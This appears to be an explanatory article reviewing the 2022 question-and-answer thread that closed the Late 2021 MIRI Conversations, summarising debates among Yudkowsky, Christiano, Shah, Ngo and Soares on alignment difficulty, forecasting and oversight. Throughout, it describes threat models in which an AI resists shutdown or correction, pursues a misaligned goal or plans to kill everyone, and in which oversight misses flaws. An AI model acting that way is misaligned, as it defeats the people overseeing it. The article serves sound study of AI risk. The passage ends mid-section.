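# The March 2022 question-and-answer thread that closed the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

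## The 2021 conversations, the closing thread and the disagreements left open

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chatroom debates about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted them. Its researchers, chiefly co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated people from other organisations who also worry about AI but rate humanity's chances much higher than he does. The series ended with an open question-and-answer thread on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded. Five of the debaters offered to take questions there, most likely on 2 March 2022.

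Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Aligning such a system means getting it to pursue what its makers intend. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A crux is a point in a disagreement on which changing one side's mind would also change its conclusion.

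The main debates ran from 5 September to 27 November 2021. MIRI called the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw" in its index of the series. In the first part, Yudkowsky mostly debates Richard Ngo about how hard alignment is. In the second, he mostly debates Paul Christiano about how fast AI will advance. The participants vary in the third part, which ends with Rohin Shah. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the logs, and Matthew Graves helped format them, according to Bensinger's series page, *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The last log came out on 28 February 2022, the day before MIRI announced the question session in its newsletter. By then the series had reached 198,846 words, according to a reader who took the figure from LessWrong's counter.

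### Where the five stood

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked at MIRI, Christiano at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Ngo at OpenAI and Shah at DeepMind. All five spoke for themselves, not their employers.

The most compact statement of Yudkowsky's case comes from an opponent. Shah summarised it in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2022), his digest of research in the field, in an issue about disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists". The argument has four steps:

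1. Developers will keep improving AI until they reach AGI. At that point either somebody careless destroys the world, or somebody else first uses an AGI for a pivotal act, a large, decisive action that ends the period in which anyone could build a catastrophic AI.
2. Both outcomes require plans that reshape the world, and the simplest way to get such plans is consequentialism. In these debates the word means choosing actions by searching for those that bring about a given outcome, obstacles included.
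3. Training selects for systems that do impressive things, so it will eventually produce this kind of reasoning. It does not fix the goal that the reasoning serves, and most goals are easier to reach for a system that survives and gains power.
4. None of the proposed remedies breaks the chain.

Shah had sent a draft to Yudkowsky, who objected to the phrase "main argument". Yudkowsky wrote that he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasized different points if asked different questions. The published version therefore presents the four steps as his argument in that one dialogue.

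Soares added an analogy to explain why an off switch is harder to build than it sounds. He compared a plan to a laser that must hit a small, distant target, and so has to refocus in fog and steer around mirrors. People who try to shut the AI down or change its aim are more fog and mirrors. The designers therefore want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause, which MIRI quotes Soares as calling "a very unnatural sort of object".

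Ngo doubted that consequentialism was a precise enough concept to predict how real systems would behave, and asked for advance predictions to test whether it was more than an evocative metaphor. He also suggested ways to avoid catastrophe. An AI well short of world-destroying ability might do better alignment research than people can. A system might state plans without carrying them out, or reason under constraints. It might aim at plans with certain properties, such as corrigibility, a readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to make a real difference to alignment research is almost certainly dangerous already, and that executing a plan nobody understands can be fatal. He granted that constrained or corrigible systems are possible, but argued that the constraints tend to weaken the reasoning that makes such systems useful, and he did not expect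 the first AGI to have them.

Christiano's quarrel with Yudkowsky was over takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In MIRI's summary, Christiano held that the essential technology already existed in systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that more computing power would increase its impact gradually and predictably over the coming decades. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that its arrival would probably come as a surprise, and that it would then move very quickly to abilities that could save or destroy the world. (The summary is Bensinger's, so it is one camp's wording of the other camp's view.)

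Although Shah was labelled an optimist, he agreed with the pessimists that consequentialist reasoning is frightening, that high-impact plans need it, and that people will build systems that have it. In the Alignment Newsletter, he attributed his remaining optimism to three disagreements.

The first disagreement concerns partial safeguards, which do not solve the problem but raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. For example, a system that only states plans can cause extinction only if its plans are so complicated that the people carrying them out don't notice where they lead. Shah thought there was a real chance that such safeguards would keep working up to the level of ability that a pivotal act requires. The dispute is therefore about whether the safeguards fail above or below that level, and nobody in 2022 could say where either threshold lay.

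Second, he argued that the reasoning is dangerous only if aimed at a bad goal, and he gave decent odds to a good enough goal emerging without much alignment effort. Third, he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects. He regretted that the debate had not focused on whether an AI that is not yet frightening can improve alignment research, which he called a major crux. He thought different views of AI progress lay behind it. He expected the shallow rules of thumb inside AI systems to deepen smoothly until they amount to planning, and he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper break between such rules and planning.

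### The thread of March 2022

*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022) invited readers to raise any relevant topic, point to passages that deserved more attention or ask the participants questions. Bensinger carried over questions from the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. The thread grew to 199 comments, and Shah was still answering a month after the scheduled day.

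Shah also answered far more questions than anyone else, on topics from government regulation to whether an AI could be aligned with the interests of a simulated glider. Christiano took up four subjects: his way of forecasting, the contents of an imaginary AGI textbook, what happens when an alignment method stops working on stronger systems, and how many people could do useful alignment research. Soares wrote a handful of comments, and Ngo wrote two in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Yudkowsky mostly gave short replies. When a new doctoral student asked him for advice on entering the field, he said in two sentences that he had none to give. When a reader named Raemon asked Yudkowsky, Shah and perhaps Ngo how literally to take the talk of pivotal acts, Shah answered for himself, and someone else answered on Yudkowsky's behalf, using what the commenter called "my Eliezer-model". The thread therefore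 contains a lot about Shah's views and little about Ngo's, and a fair amount of what it contains about Yudkowsky is second-hand.

Some direct questions got no visible answer from the people they were meant for:

- Ben Pace asked Yudkowsky and Soares which work by other people had changed their minds or given them useful insights.
- Pace also asked Yudkowsky what he could see in the world that would make him think humanity was ready to use a "miracle", Yudkowsky's word for a development that violates his gloomy model in a good direction. Pace suggested a secret breakthrough on the scale of GPT-3 by a group that cared about alignment.
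- A reader called dxu, no longer sure what "corrigibility" meant after reading the dialogues, hoped to hear from Yudkowsky or anyone else involved in inventing the term. Only other readers replied.
- Soares asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a story, in concrete detail, in which things go well. Shah alone responded, with a document a couple of years old that he said did not totally answer the question.

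Silence in a comment section is weak evidence of anything, since the five had other work to do. Still, answers to the second and fourth of these would have been very valuable. Pace asked the leading pessimist what better prospects would look like, and Soares asked the optimists to describe a specific future that others could criticize. Apart from Shah's old document, neither of them got what they asked for.

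### No official summary

The reader who supplied the word count also asked whether anyone was working on a summary. Bensinger was not, beyond what he called the "extremely cursory" notes on MIRI's website. He was keen for others to try, and preferred deep responses to part of the material over a shallow summary of all of it. He also wanted the responses to be personal, covering what the writers took away, what they objected to and how much they had changed their minds, because part of the point was for people to work out their own models of the problem.

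Pace had talked with him about turning the logs into a little book, but promised nothing. Pace would have cut down the long stretch in which Christiano and Yudkowsky negotiated a bet. Another reader, Gyrodiot, wanted a list of the fundamental points the debaters agreed on. Bensinger's preference makes sense if the aim is to get more people thinking, but it left no account of the outcome that both camps had accepted.

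A commenter named Signer asked what the exchange had been for. Signer supposed that nearly everyone involved put more than 5% on everybody dying if developers just kept scaling up their systems, and thought that was already reason enough to work on global coordination. Shah replied that changing his P(doom) had not been one of his goals. (Elsewhere in the thread he put it at 20%, conditional on AGI arriving in 2030.) He wrote that such numbers can help a funder compare causes, but that a large gap between two people's numbers usually means they reason from very different underlying models, and he wanted to understand those models. Gaining a new model that he actually believed in would probably matter more than the rest of a year's work. Adopting Yudkowsky's would completely change his research because, as Shah understood it, that model implies the research is useless. He had not particularly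 expected to be converted, and afterwards he could not point to specific changes of mind. But he said he could now imitate Yudkowsky's position much better, well enough to come closer to passing for a believer.

In a second reply to Signer, another participant agreed with Shah and called caring about the risk at all a small but indispensable step. The participant then listed questions on which people in the field seem to disagree a lot. This is the broadest list of open questions in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

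| Group | Questions in dispute |
|---|---|
| Alignment | How hard is it, and what are the central obstacles? Is it hard like writing a secure operating system that works the first time, or like the engineering and logistics of the Manhattan Project? Which research directions are potentially useful, and which plans for an aligned AGI have a chance? |
| Deployment | What should the first AGI systems be aligned to do? Should people plan for one large disruptive act, or for a slow roll-out of regulations and agreements among a few large actors? |
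| Information spread | How much secrecy should cover ideas that also make AI more capable, now and in the endgame? |
| Path to AGI | Is AGI a scaled-up GPT-3, or are key insights missing? Does hardware or software hold it back, and how much data and computing power will it need? How far off is it, can anyone time it, and will progress be continuous? Will it come from deep learning? If it comes from a new paradigm, will that be early, among a few fringe researchers, or late, in large corporations? Will there be warning shots, and would they help? Are there really different paths, and can humanity choose among them? |
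| Actors | Will an established organisation, a start-up, an academic group or a government get there first? What role should governments play, and can anyone get them to play it well? |

Events could settle some of the groups of questions more fully than others. Time alone should answer much of "Path to AGI" and the first question under "Actors". The "Alignment" questions are harder to settle, because Yudkowsky thinks humanity would not survive failing the decisive test. The list also has no heading for disagreements about the mechanisms of intelligence, which come up in several of the groups. In another exchange, Shah called these disagreements far more important than whether institutions behave sensibly.

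Signer was not persuaded, and argued that if caring about the risk is indispensable, it should come first. Spreading even a less pessimistic model looked to Signer like a better use of effort than reconciling the models of people who were already worried. Signer wanted developers to refuse to scale up systems that carry a 5% chance of catastrophe, and to explain to everyone else why they should refuse too. No answer appears in the visible thread. The objection has force, since both camps' models already supported that much restraint. But it doesn't settle what the researchers themselves should work on, which depends almost entirely on which model they accept.

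Ngo was the most doubtful that more debate would help. In a closing statement that the commenter Vaniver quoted in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he said that Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence were not too implausible, but that he did not find them compelling enough to rely on as heavily as Yudkowsky did. He thought that their differing attitudes to high-level abstractions had constrained the whole discussion, as had happened in the "Foom" debate, an earlier dispute over whether AI would improve itself explosively. Such attitudes are hard to pin down, and further argument would probably run into them again, so Ngo recommended that people try to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to derive its conclusions afresh and explain them in new ways that would expose clearer cruxes.

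Vaniver took this up by asking about Yudkowsky's "mainline", roughly the single concrete course of events a person treats as the leading hypothesis about the future. Vaniver wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to speak from his mainline, while others often seemed to offer statements that were merely not absurd. Shah and Christiano both disputed this description, and the argument that followed became the longest in the thread.

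## Whether optimistic forecasts hide contradictions

In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Vaniver suggested three reasons why only Yudkowsky seemed to speak from a mainline. The others might have equally complete pictures but be worse at showing them, or less interested in doing so. They might think differently from Yudkowsky. Or the contrast might be an illusion, and Yudkowsky might use narrow models like everyone else but trust them to apply more broadly. Vaniver was bothered by an exchange in which Ngo seemed to counterbalance Yudkowsky's pessimism with deliberate optimism instead of saying what he expected.

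Christiano replied that he has a broad distribution over possible worlds and usually answers questions with probabilities. He thought this let him answer a much wider range of questions than Yudkowsky, who sometimes answers that the future is hard to predict. He attributed Vaniver's impression to moderate differences in thinking and a large difference in communication style, partly from different standards for discussion. He also distrusted neat stories that fit everything, which he thought usually work only in hindsight and often not even then.

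Shah's answer was similar. When he calls something "not absurd", he means that his probability distribution gives it a non-trivial chance. That distribution is his complete picture, and there is no further step that turns a 5% chance into zero. An ideal reasoner keeps a list of hypotheses and shifts probability among them as evidence comes in, so talking only about a mainline sounded to Shah like keeping one hypothesis and dropping the rest. He was happy to have a mainline about whether rain wets the sidewalk, but saw no reason to expect one about something as uncertain as the future of AI.

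Part of this disagreement was about the word "mainline". Shah took it to mean a confident view that puts more than 50% probability on particular answers to many questions at once. Vaniver had picked the word up from Yudkowsky and meant only the hypothesis with more weight than any other. Vaniver compared it to a start-up's plan in which everything works, which is useful to the founders even if they think events will almost certainly not follow it exactly. Shah said that by this definition he had sometimes been speaking from his mainline, and that whenever he discussed possible worlds he was discussing one of his top ten. Another participant pointed out that someone with ten very different scenarios at about 10% each would have to choose a mainline more or less arbitrarily.

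Having a mainline therefore isn't much of a virtue in itself. The more serious criticism is that people who claim a broad distribution over futures may not have one, because some of the futures they include are impossible.

### One worked example

Soares argued explicitly that optimistic forecasts can hide contradictions. He accepted that people can hold several scenarios in mind and speak about them in probabilities, but he worried that they often break scenarios down into properties and reason about those instead. Someone who thinks of numbers as "even" or "odd" without picturing any particular number can end up claiming to picture one that is both. The way to avoid this is to give a single case that has all the claimed properties together. Showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't show that one number can be both. Soares thought that almost nobody visibly tries to give such a case for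 hopeful AGI scenarios.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explained the same check in terms of mathematical modelling. A modeller writes down conditions that a system should satisfy, such as conservation of energy or market efficiency, and hopes to derive predictions from them. Before doing so, it is worth finding one example that satisfies every condition. If there is one, the conditions are consistent. The example also shows which features the conditions fix and which they leave free, and a fixed feature that looks unrealistic is a warning. For uncertain forecasts, the modeller looks for one example that fits most of the things that tend to happen. Wentworth stressed that the example doesn't need to be likely. (A commenter, habryka, added a passage in which the physicist Richard Feynman describes doing this with theorems. As mathematicians listed their conditions, he pictured balls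 that changed colour and grew hair, and checked the conclusion against them.)

Shah agreed that the technique is very useful, though he wouldn't have called it "mainline prediction". He said he had already used it on debate, a training scheme he had described to Yudkowsky in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last of the chat logs. In debate, two copies of one neural network answer a question and then argue, a person decides which answer is better, and training rewards the winner. Yudkowsky pressed for specifics until Shah described a version he called "stupidly inefficient". Yudkowsky then objected that a system that worked only with text would lose out to a rival with broader training, and Shah agreed that this version wasn't competitive.

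That episode supports Soares more than Shah. A hopeful future requires an alignment method that works and that developers can use without falling behind their competitors. Shah gave up competitiveness to get an example with the technical properties he was trying to demonstrate. He expected people to use a better version in the real world, but he would have needed to describe that version.

One example proves that a set of properties is possible, but gives little information about how probable it is. Shah denied that doom is nearly inevitable. That position requires good outcomes to be reasonably likely, which a single consistent story could not have shown. Failing to think of an example also does not prove that none exists.

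In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Soares still asked for a story, one that had "implausibly concrete details" but belonged to a largish cluster of outcomes that the teller found plausible. He especially wanted to hear how people would use the first AGI systems and what would prevent a catastrophic deployment. Shah offered an old document from his time at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He had written it in one sitting, and he still endorsed the gist of what it said about the uses of AI systems and about what happens among organisations. But it dealt mostly with the period before any system could kill everyone, and it barely touched on the mechanisms of intelligence, where he thought the disagreement lay.

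An anonymous reader found a gap in the document. The reader expected working interpretability tools, which show what is going on inside a neural network, to reveal that the AI plans to kill everyone as soon as it can, without providing a fix that would survive further gains in ability. The story would then still need a miracle at the last moment. Shah "totally agreed" that the document didn't address this.

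### Freely combined surface desiderata

In the log with Shah, Yudkowsky argued that such stories are scarce because people stay optimistic about AGI by keeping their ideas of it abstract. His example was "an AGI that just helps humans". When asked how powerful this AGI is, its advocate can briefly imagine it handing over recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology, and when asked how safe it is, can imagine it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem. The phrase fits both, so nobody notices that the powerful system and the safe one are different.

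Yudkowsky later argued that any consistent and reasonable story about underlying mechanisms gives a less optimistic forecast than people get by "freely combining surface desiderata", that is, by combining desirable features without checking that one mechanism could produce them all. He compared alignment optimists to alchemists who, knowing nothing about the structure of matter, could hope for one metal with the shine of gold, the hardness of steel and the ability of flesh to heal itself.

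Vaniver thought the principle was right but needed a small correction. The consistent story is *no more* optimistic than the free combination, rather than always less optimistic, because the desired features might turn out to be compatible. But a forecaster who doesn't know whether they are compatible should still expect to become somewhat less optimistic after checking. Vaniver had learned this from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable-sounding requirements. Vaniver believed the theorem only after trying, in response to a comment, to write out a whole voting rule and finding that the imagined rule didn't exist.

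Shah accepted the abstract principle too, but denied that it had much to do with his disagreement with Yudkowsky. One reason was that the principle shows only that the chance of doom is above zero, not that doom is nearly certain. Someone who freely combined the most optimistic features would put the chance near zero, but Shah's own figure was far higher. Christiano didn't put it near zero either. The first agreement listed in his *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

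Shah also said that his method was more disciplined than combining features. He predicted what AI systems would be like from what training selects for, whereas Yudkowsky reasoned about which internal mechanisms could produce the selected behaviour. Shah thought that the relative reliability of the two kinds of argument might be a crux. He granted that reasoning from mechanisms would be more reliable with perfect knowledge of them, but nobody has that. Vaniver replied that an argument from selection must eventually correspond to some mechanism, or it can mislead in the way Yudkowsky described. Even one unchecked assumption might let somebody believe the chance of doom is 5% when it is really 100%.

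The log offers some evidence on whether vagueness was the problem. Shah gave concrete examples of how AI could help with alignment: an assistant that gives readable names to the parts of a neural network, one that rewrites a network as ordinary Python code, and one that searches for inputs on which another system misbehaves. Yudkowsky didn't call these impossible, but he replied that they were familiar ideas and wouldn't be enough, because better transparency would give people stronger evidence of an AI's lethal plans without giving them a way to change those plans. The examples shifted the argument to how hard alignment is but didn't settle it.

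Shah complained that stories of doom were also short on detail. Yudkowsky gave one about a scaled-up version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games. But when Shah asked which misaligned goal the system would pursue, Yudkowsky thought it would be very hard to guess in advance, and offered to invent "weird false specifics". Shah accepted that people aren't safe just because nobody has a good concrete story of doom. The same reasoning applies to hopeful stories, so a lack of concrete ones doesn't mean that people are doomed.

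### The dispute in numbers

Shah's main reply to Vaniver was that a model with more unchecked assumptions is less reliable, but that predicting it will err towards optimism also requires assuming that its user is biased towards optimism. Vaniver answered that this seemed true of human psychology but not of the mathematics, because removing a constraint can never make it less likely that a solution exists.

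Shah thought he and Vaniver had different procedures in mind. In Vaniver's, someone describes possible plans by their features, treats the features as independent, and searches for a combination that would solve the problem. Shah agreed that this procedure will find solutions that don't exist but won't overlook real ones. In his own procedure, he estimates the probability of each relevant claim about the world, such as that a pile of simple rules of thumb can add up to human-level intelligence. To judge a plan, he multiplies the probabilities of the claims that must be true for it to work. He claimed that this procedure isn't inherently biased towards optimism.

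They tested the claim on whole numbers. Half of them are even and half are odd, so someone who treats the two properties as independent will conclude that a random number has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of being both. The true chance is 0, so the estimate is too optimistic. Shah's counterexample was a number that is even and divisible by 4. Multiplying gives 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, which is too pessimistic, because every number divisible by 4 is even and the true chance is therefore 1/4.

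Vaniver replied that even in the second example, the best that can happen is that a condition turns out to be superfluous. Extra conditions indeed never enlarge the set of solutions, but this doesn't establish a bias, because multiplying by another probability already shrinks the estimate and may shrink it too much. If two properties have probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance of having both can range from zero (or *p* + *q* − 1, if that is positive) to the smaller of *p* and *q*. The product *pq* always lies within this range, and in both of the number examples it is exactly in the middle. It is too high when the properties tend to exclude each other and too low when they tend to occur together, so Shah was right about single estimates.

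Vaniver's point about searching was stronger. Suppose somebody gives each number an independent 1/4 chance of being both even and odd. The estimated chance of finding at least one such number among four is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%, and among twenty it is above 99%. The true chance is zero, so searching more numbers makes the estimate worse.

Shah agreed that estimates of this form go wrong systematically, and gave an alignment version that he said he would never use. Suppose ten alignment schemes each have a 10% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if all ten work exactly when one shared assumption is true, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being true, the chance that at least one works is still 10%.

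Shah's denial that he reasons this way is believable, but it doesn't entirely remove the problem. A research field can run the search without any one person doing the multiplication, because many people propose plans and the field pays most attention to those that look best. A plan with an unnoticed contradiction will tend to look better than it should, so the favourites will be over-rated on average. This is a good reason to mark down the most promising-looking plan, but it doesn't establish by how much, and it can't show by itself that doom is nearly certain.

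Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect a bias towards optimism. He cited experiments in which people's "expected case" was indistinguishable from their "best case", while reality came out worse than their "worst case". He also argued that surprises are mostly bad when engineers work with powerful forces. For example, a rocket designer who has made a mistake doesn't usually find that the steel was stronger than expected and the rocket came back with fewer scratches. Shah said he usually agreed, for each separate problem, that guaranteeing safety would require solving it, but not that everyone would almost certainly die if it went unsolved. He offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as their ideas failed, but withdrew the offer when he realised that the failure Yudkowsky had in mind was a superintelligence killing everyone.

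It is hard to tell whether someone has this kind of bias by asking them. Raemon, another commenter, described being told repeatedly that a certain argument was a rationalisation, and denying it each time. Eventually Raemon realised that both sides had been right, because Raemon had good reasons and was also biased.

### Bioreactors and Dota

Vaniver also gave a real example, cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells in tanks called bioreactors. According to an analysis that Vaniver cited, a bigger bioreactor does better on some criteria and a smaller one does better on others. Projections assumed great progress on all of the criteria because progress was possible on each separately, but achieving it all together would require bioreactors that are both much bigger and much smaller. A porous material can sometimes resolve such a conflict if one criterion depends on volume and the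 other on surface area, because it can combine a tiny volume with an enormous surface. As Vaniver read the analysis, both criteria here depended on volume, so this solution wouldn't work.

Shah conceded that if this was correct, his method would be too optimistic about cultured meat until somebody noticed the conflict. He offered OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 at the highest level, as the opposite case. Observers had listed many abilities that such a system would need, including planning at several levels, coping with hidden information, cooperating with teammates and understanding cause and effect. It seemed very unlikely that one algorithm would have them all. As Shah understood it, even OpenAI expected to need a special method for planning in layers. But a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with some adjustments to the rewards and the training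 conditions, was enough to produce these abilities together.

Multiplying probabilities as if requirements were independent is especially misleading when the list is long. If a project has ten requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, multiplying gives about an 11% chance of meeting them all. If they all depend on the same underlying cause, that chance could be as high as 80%.

Both cases are real, and each person chose one that suited their side, but the cases aren't equally close to the alignment problem. OpenAI Five shows that many *abilities* can arrive together from one simple method, which is roughly what Yudkowsky fears. The hopeful scenarios need great ability to arrive together with safety. In the log, Yudkowsky said that wanting safely weak systems to do world-saving work was like asking for "nonwet water". If he is right, alignment is like the bioreactor. Shah agreed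 that powerful plans require dangerous reasoning, but he saw no strong reason why that reasoning should be aimed at the wrong goal. If he is right, power and good aims might well go together. The arithmetic is equally consistent with both views, and neither case shows whether the correlation between ability and safety is positive or negative.

When Vaniver asked how Shah's method avoids missing inconsistencies, Shah said that it doesn't, and that he couldn't see how anyone's could, since nobody can fill in every detail of the future. But with enough time, he can check whether two particular facts are compatible, or add detail to a partly described world until he finds a contradiction. He can also choose facts that depend less on each other, for instance by asking how things will stand a certain number of years before the critical period instead of in a given calendar year. This is fairly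 close to what Soares and Wentworth wanted, but they and Shah disagreed about how much of it the optimists had done. Shah objected to any suggestion that he left the fault-finding to Yudkowsky. He said he tried to find flaws in his own proposals and usually disagreed with Yudkowsky about what was wrong with them.

### Regularities that hold in every world

Christiano offered an explanation for much of this, though he called it a guess. He thought Yudkowsky believes that many strong regularities hold across all plausible futures. In this account, when someone describes a hopeful world, Yudkowsky looks for a feature that breaks one of those regularities, and that feature strikes him as obviously improbable. The other person sees it as one detail in one of many possible scenarios. Any scenario is improbable once it has enough detail, so to them an improbable detail doesn't seem like much of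 an objection. Asking both people to describe their mainlines won't help, because each would describe an unlikely world.

Vaniver found this plausible and used it to explain how Yudkowsky could have a mainline. It is very easy to predict that the number of apples sold will equal the number bought, but much harder to predict their price. Someone who makes only the first kind of prediction can be confident about a future that is otherwise uncertain. On Christiano's account, people should ask Yudkowsky for an argument that his regularities are as dependable as the one about apples. A more detailed hopeful story would only give him more places to find a violation of them.

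Ngo, who had already blamed differing attitudes to abstractions for holding the debate back, doubted that Vaniver's original impression was evidence for either side. He reasoned that other people will seem to be offering disconnected, merely "not absurd" statements whether they know less about a subject than you do or you are overconfident about it. He added that the roles appeared to reverse when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to forecast machine learning over the next decade. Vaniver saw a similarity but thought the cases were different, because in those forecasts Yudkowsky tended to disclaim any special knowledge, while Christiano was willing to be specific.

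Yudkowsky had contrasted the sentences in political history books with those of people imagining how politics could go well. Ngo also argued that a history book written to Yudkowsky's standards would have left out "and then we survived the cold war". Vaniver guessed that a Yudkowsky living in the 1930s would have given nuclear weapons a 3% to 30% chance of turning out okay, compared with 0.03% to 3% for AGI now. If those figures are right, surviving the cold war counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's way of forecasting, but Vaniver chose them already knowing the outcome.

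## What it would take to align a powerful AI, and what failure would look like

In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Shah told Raemon he supposed that oversight has to reach some unknown strength before a trained AI does what its overseers intended. Oversight here means whatever people and tools do to judge and correct the AI's behaviour during training and use. Shah's P(doom) depends mainly on whether the people training powerful systems reach that strength. He thought technical alignment methods would affect this most, though how sensibly institutions behave would matter too.

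### Unlimited oversight

Shah used a thought experiment to show that sufficiently strong oversight would work. With infinite capacity for oversight, people could understand everything about an AI system and re-engineer it to be safe. He didn't expect anyone to have that capacity. He normally uses the idea to answer people who argue that everyone will die because a malicious superintelligence can game any oversight process.

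Vaniver wasn't convinced, arguing that somebody who could see every detail of an AGI's thinking would still not understand their own mind. They might not know whether the AGI should serve their present wishes or their later ones, or which side of an inner conflict it should take. Shah replied that such philosophical difficulties are the user's problem and not part of what he means by alignment. He saw a different weakness, which is that overseers who know the exact program and how it came about might still fail to predict what it will do over a long time, though he felt they would do fine anyway.

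Vaniver also compared the argument to saying that an infinitely good engine would make a perfect car. Shah thought the comparison failed, because he can easily describe how a car with a perfect engine crashes: the steering breaks. He struggled to tell a story of doom in which the overseers know everything that the AI knows. Vaniver offered some:

- The overseers evaluate every action the AI takes, which makes the project too slow to compete.
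- The overseers get all the information they ask for, but ask for too little. They learn that the AI will cure cancer and press the button, without checking whether people will still be able to build other AIs afterwards.
- The overseers find something terrible in the AI's plan, but before they can fix it, somebody steals the code and runs it because the plan is good enough for them.

Shah was talking only about the technical problems of outer and inner alignment, which are, roughly, giving a system the right objective and getting it to pursue that objective. He had not meant to describe a method that was competitive or secure against theft. He also asked where the misleading information would come from in the case of the overseers who ask too little and, if the AI had made that information convincing, why they wouldn't notice.

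Vaniver answered that this failure can happen without deception, because the operators' checklist will be too short. Programmers fix the bugs that visibly stop a program from working, but they find other unintended behaviour only if somebody thinks to test for it, a user runs into it, or an attacker looks for it. Vaniver also distrusted inspecting finished systems and throwing out the bad ones, since this selects for systems whose faults the inspection misses, and thought it would be better to know how to build a safe system.

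The point about the checklist is the most damaging, because overseers can have access to information without examining it. Vaniver conceded that the point is much weaker if unlimited oversight also means that understanding the system takes no time. Shah suggested dropping the subject. Shah's thought experiment works as a reply to the people he aimed it at, but it doesn't show how much oversight is enough. The amount needed probably also rises as systems improve, because overseers have to know everything the AI knows, and a more capable AI knows more.

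### Could a theorem-prover solve alignment?

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every case, including those no overseer thought to check. In the first of the chat logs, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said that if an AI that only proved theorems could save the world, that would immediately become the obvious research to pursue. He imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. A fairly shallow system might then be enough if it memorised vast numbers of proof patterns through self-play and searched very deeply. But he saw no significant overlap between proving such a theorem and helping to solve alignment.

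An anonymous reader in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thought of inner alignment as a mathematical problem. The reader suggested that if people could state it precisely, a theorem-prover could solve it without knowing anything about the universe or human beings, so it wouldn't be steering the world toward any outcome. The reader asked why that should be lethal, and guessed Yudkowsky would worry that a program searching for a solution might end up running one of the dangerous optimizers it was investigating.

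Yudkowsky instead replied that if people could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, "we would be a great deal closer to survival than we are in reality". He added that nothing works or can work this way.

The reader then sketched the kind of statement they had in mind:

∃ *f* : (A→R)→A such that P(*f*)

Here A is the set of possible actions, and a function of type A→R assigns a result to each action. The function *f* takes that whole assignment as input and returns one action, so it is a method of choosing. P is some safety property, such as never creating other optimizers that make *f* fail at its objective. The reader hoped that a proof would supply a particular *f* and guarantee that it has the property. They asked whether the problem was that people couldn't write such a theorem, that it wouldn't help, that searching for a proof was dangerous, or something else.

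The answer, apparently Yudkowsky's again, was that people couldn't write the theorem, and that the added danger of the search didn't matter by comparison. They wouldn't know how to state, for example, that an AGI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and invent all the technology this requires, without destroying the world. Anyone who could state that would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI".

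Soares explained the difficulty through the type of *f*, writing O, for outcome, where the reader had written R. Loosely speaking, the type describes an agent, because a function of this type takes in an account of how actions lead to outcomes and returns an action. Suppose P is the statement that *f* always picks the best action. A function that does this already exists, called argmax. Given scores of 2, 7 and 4 for three actions, it returns the action that scored 7. Proving that argmax does this is easy but doesn't make anyone safer, because the hard part is getting the right scores.

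Adding a limit on computing power makes the theorem harder but doesn't fill the gap. Somebody still has to describe the real world to *f*, and Soares divided that job into four parts:

1. Find the true mathematical description of the universe.
2. Turn it into a coarser description that an optimizer can work with.
3. Calculate what follows from each action.
4. Judge how good each outcome is.

Anyone who could do all this would have solved alignment and much of the problem of building AGI, and could probably describe the aligned system directly. Soares didn't rule out that a much simpler theorem could save humanity, but he had heard of no candidate, and nobody seemed to be trying very hard to find one.

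The reader accepted that much of the work is in the scores but defended a smaller hope, a theorem that would give an AI that definitely produces the strawberries, "almost certainly while destroying the world". As the reader understood it, nobody could build even that. Someone who tried to make a paperclip-maximising AI would get one that cares about paperclips only as loosely as people care about spreading their genes. Solving this would be real progress on inner alignment, and no reply to the point is visible. But someone would still have to express the property P in symbols, and the reader admitted not really understanding what optimization is.

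Finding proofs is much less of an obstacle in 2026 than it was in 2022, because AI has become far better at mathematics. But even a better theorem-prover can work only on a statement that somebody gives it. It could settle alignment only if people supplied an exact definition of an AI that does its job without destroying the world, which Yudkowsky said they couldn't do.

A powerful theorem prover might be dangerous even if its makers had trained it only on mathematics. In the first log, Yudkowsky expected that whatever lets a mind prove hard theorems would also help it make tools and manipulate people. Ngo took GPT-3 as some evidence against this, since it could do many reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent with goals. Yudkowsky attributed GPT-3's abilities to a huge number of memorised shallow patterns, and doubted that adding more layers would be enough to produce a true AGI.

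### Asking for less than the full goal

If nobody can state everything people want, developers might aim for a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off. Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes had proposed an approach to corrigibility in his post *Consequentialism & Corrigibility*. In the thread, he asked whether it was fundamentally doomed or merely depended on solving hard open problems.

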